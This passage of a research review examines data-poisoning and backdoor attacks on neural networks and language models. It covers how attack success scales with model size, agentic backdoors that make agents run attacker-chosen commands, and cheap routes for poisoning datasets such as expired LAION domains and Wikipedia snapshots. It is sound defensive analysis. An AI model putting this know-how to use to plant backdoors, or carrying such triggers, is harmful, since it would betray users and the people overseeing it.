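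Testing this explanation on LeNet would take little compute. An experimenter could train the network on sets of between 1,000 and 60,000 clean digits, adding the same number of triggered digits with false labels to each set. The backdoor's success rate should barely depend on the number of clean digits, as long as the network gets enough updates from the poisoned ones. The experimenter could then add the same trigger to some of the clean digits and keep their correct labels. If the explanation is right, the backdoor should weaken as the number of these digits grows.

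### Model size

Larger language models usually train on more data, so it's hard to separate the effects of model size and dataset size. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, kept the dataset size at 5,000 examples and fine-tuned 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights. They poisoned between 0.5% and 2% of the examples. One dataset taught models to answer harmful requests, another taught political bias, and a third taught them to write insecure code when the prompt gave a particular year.

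Larger models generally learned more of the bad behaviour. After five passes through the data, the trend was statistically significant for harmful answers ($p=0.001$) and political bias ($p=0.022$), but not for the code backdoor ($p=0.129$). If the regression uses natural logarithms, a tenfold increase in model size corresponds to a rise of about 0.15 in the harmful-answer score, which runs from 0 to 1.

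Gemma-2, a Google model family, probably showed the opposite trend. Bowen and colleagues suggest its smallest version may be unusually vulnerable. Without Gemma-2, the code-backdoor trend also becomes significant after the first pass, but that result is weaker evidence because it depends on removing the main exception after seeing the results.

An earlier study, *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), had mixed results. With 100 poisoned samples, a model with 3 billion weights made more than twice as many of the attacker's chosen errors as one with 770 million. But as Bowen and colleagues point out, the largest model, with 11 billion weights, was less affected by an attack meant to reduce performance on other tasks. Larger models may therefore be more vulnerable to targeted poisoning but not to indiscriminate poisoning, though three models are too few to establish this.

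Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a backdoor that makes an agent run a command chosen by the attacker, a more harmful behaviour than producing gibberish. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on the same 100 billion tokens, then trained them on clean data to act as agents that issue commands to a computer. When poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining text, the more effective of two kinds of trigger worked on 13.1% of prompts in the smallest model, 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. The other kind worked on only 10.5% of prompts in the largest model.

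In these figures, a prompt counts as a success if any of 32 attempts works, so a result of 92.7% is possible even if a single attempt succeeds only about 8% of the time. An attacker may get many chances against a widely used agent, but these figures aren't comparable with ordinary attack success rates.

Unlike Souly and colleagues' German backdoor, this one survived the later clean training. The poisoned models also scored close to unpoisoned ones on ordinary tests. But 0.1% of the text is about 100 million tokens, about 240 times as many as in the 250 documents. The largest model still ran the attacker's command on some prompts when poison made up only 0.0005% of the text, or about 500,000 tokens. Hu and colleagues trained only one model per setting at these lower rates, so their results don't show how reliably so little poison works.

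### Getting poison into the training data

MNIST is a fixed set of images, and nobody can add to it by publishing a web page. Many larger datasets are easier for an attacker to poison. LAION-400M, for example, lists the web addresses of about 400 million images with their captions, and each user downloads the images separately. If a website's domain name expires, a new owner can replace the images that later users download from it.

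Carlini and colleagues calculated that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, about 40,000 images, for $60 in 2023. To see how much poison an attack would need, they replaced 1,000 images (0.00025% of the dataset) in their own copy, kept the original captions, and trained a model on the altered data. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen image in 60% of cases.

Many training sets use periodic snapshots of Wikipedia. Moderators usually remove malicious edits within minutes, but an edit stays in any snapshot taken before its removal. Carlini and colleagues recommended taking snapshots of articles in random order or delaying new edits so that moderators have time to check them.

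They found no evidence that anyone had used the expired-domain attack. They searched two image datasets for websites that had changed owners and begun serving different images, and none looked malicious. The search used data up to 2022, so it can't rule out later attacks. Publishing a hash of every image would prevent this kind of substitution, but it would also reject images with harmless changes. By August 2022, about 183 million of LAION-400M's images had changed, so a strict check would have discarded nearly half the dataset.

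An attacker can also poison a finished model and publish the result. In July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, demonstrated this with an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. Ten poisoned examples were enough to make the model reliably write code with a serious security flaw, according to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, which cites The Register. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft security article, describes a similar risk from poisoned datasets and downloaded models used in coding agents.

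Paxton-Fear's demonstration makes it plausible that one person could cheaply plant a backdoor in a model. It doesn't show that ten examples are generally enough, especially since *SilentCall* needed at least 750 for a different behaviour. Digital Trends also reports that larger models were easier to poison, but gives no success rates or number of runs. Most of Bowen and colleagues' results show the same pattern. A controlled study would repeat the fine-tuning with ten clean examples and count how often the model still wrote the same flaw.
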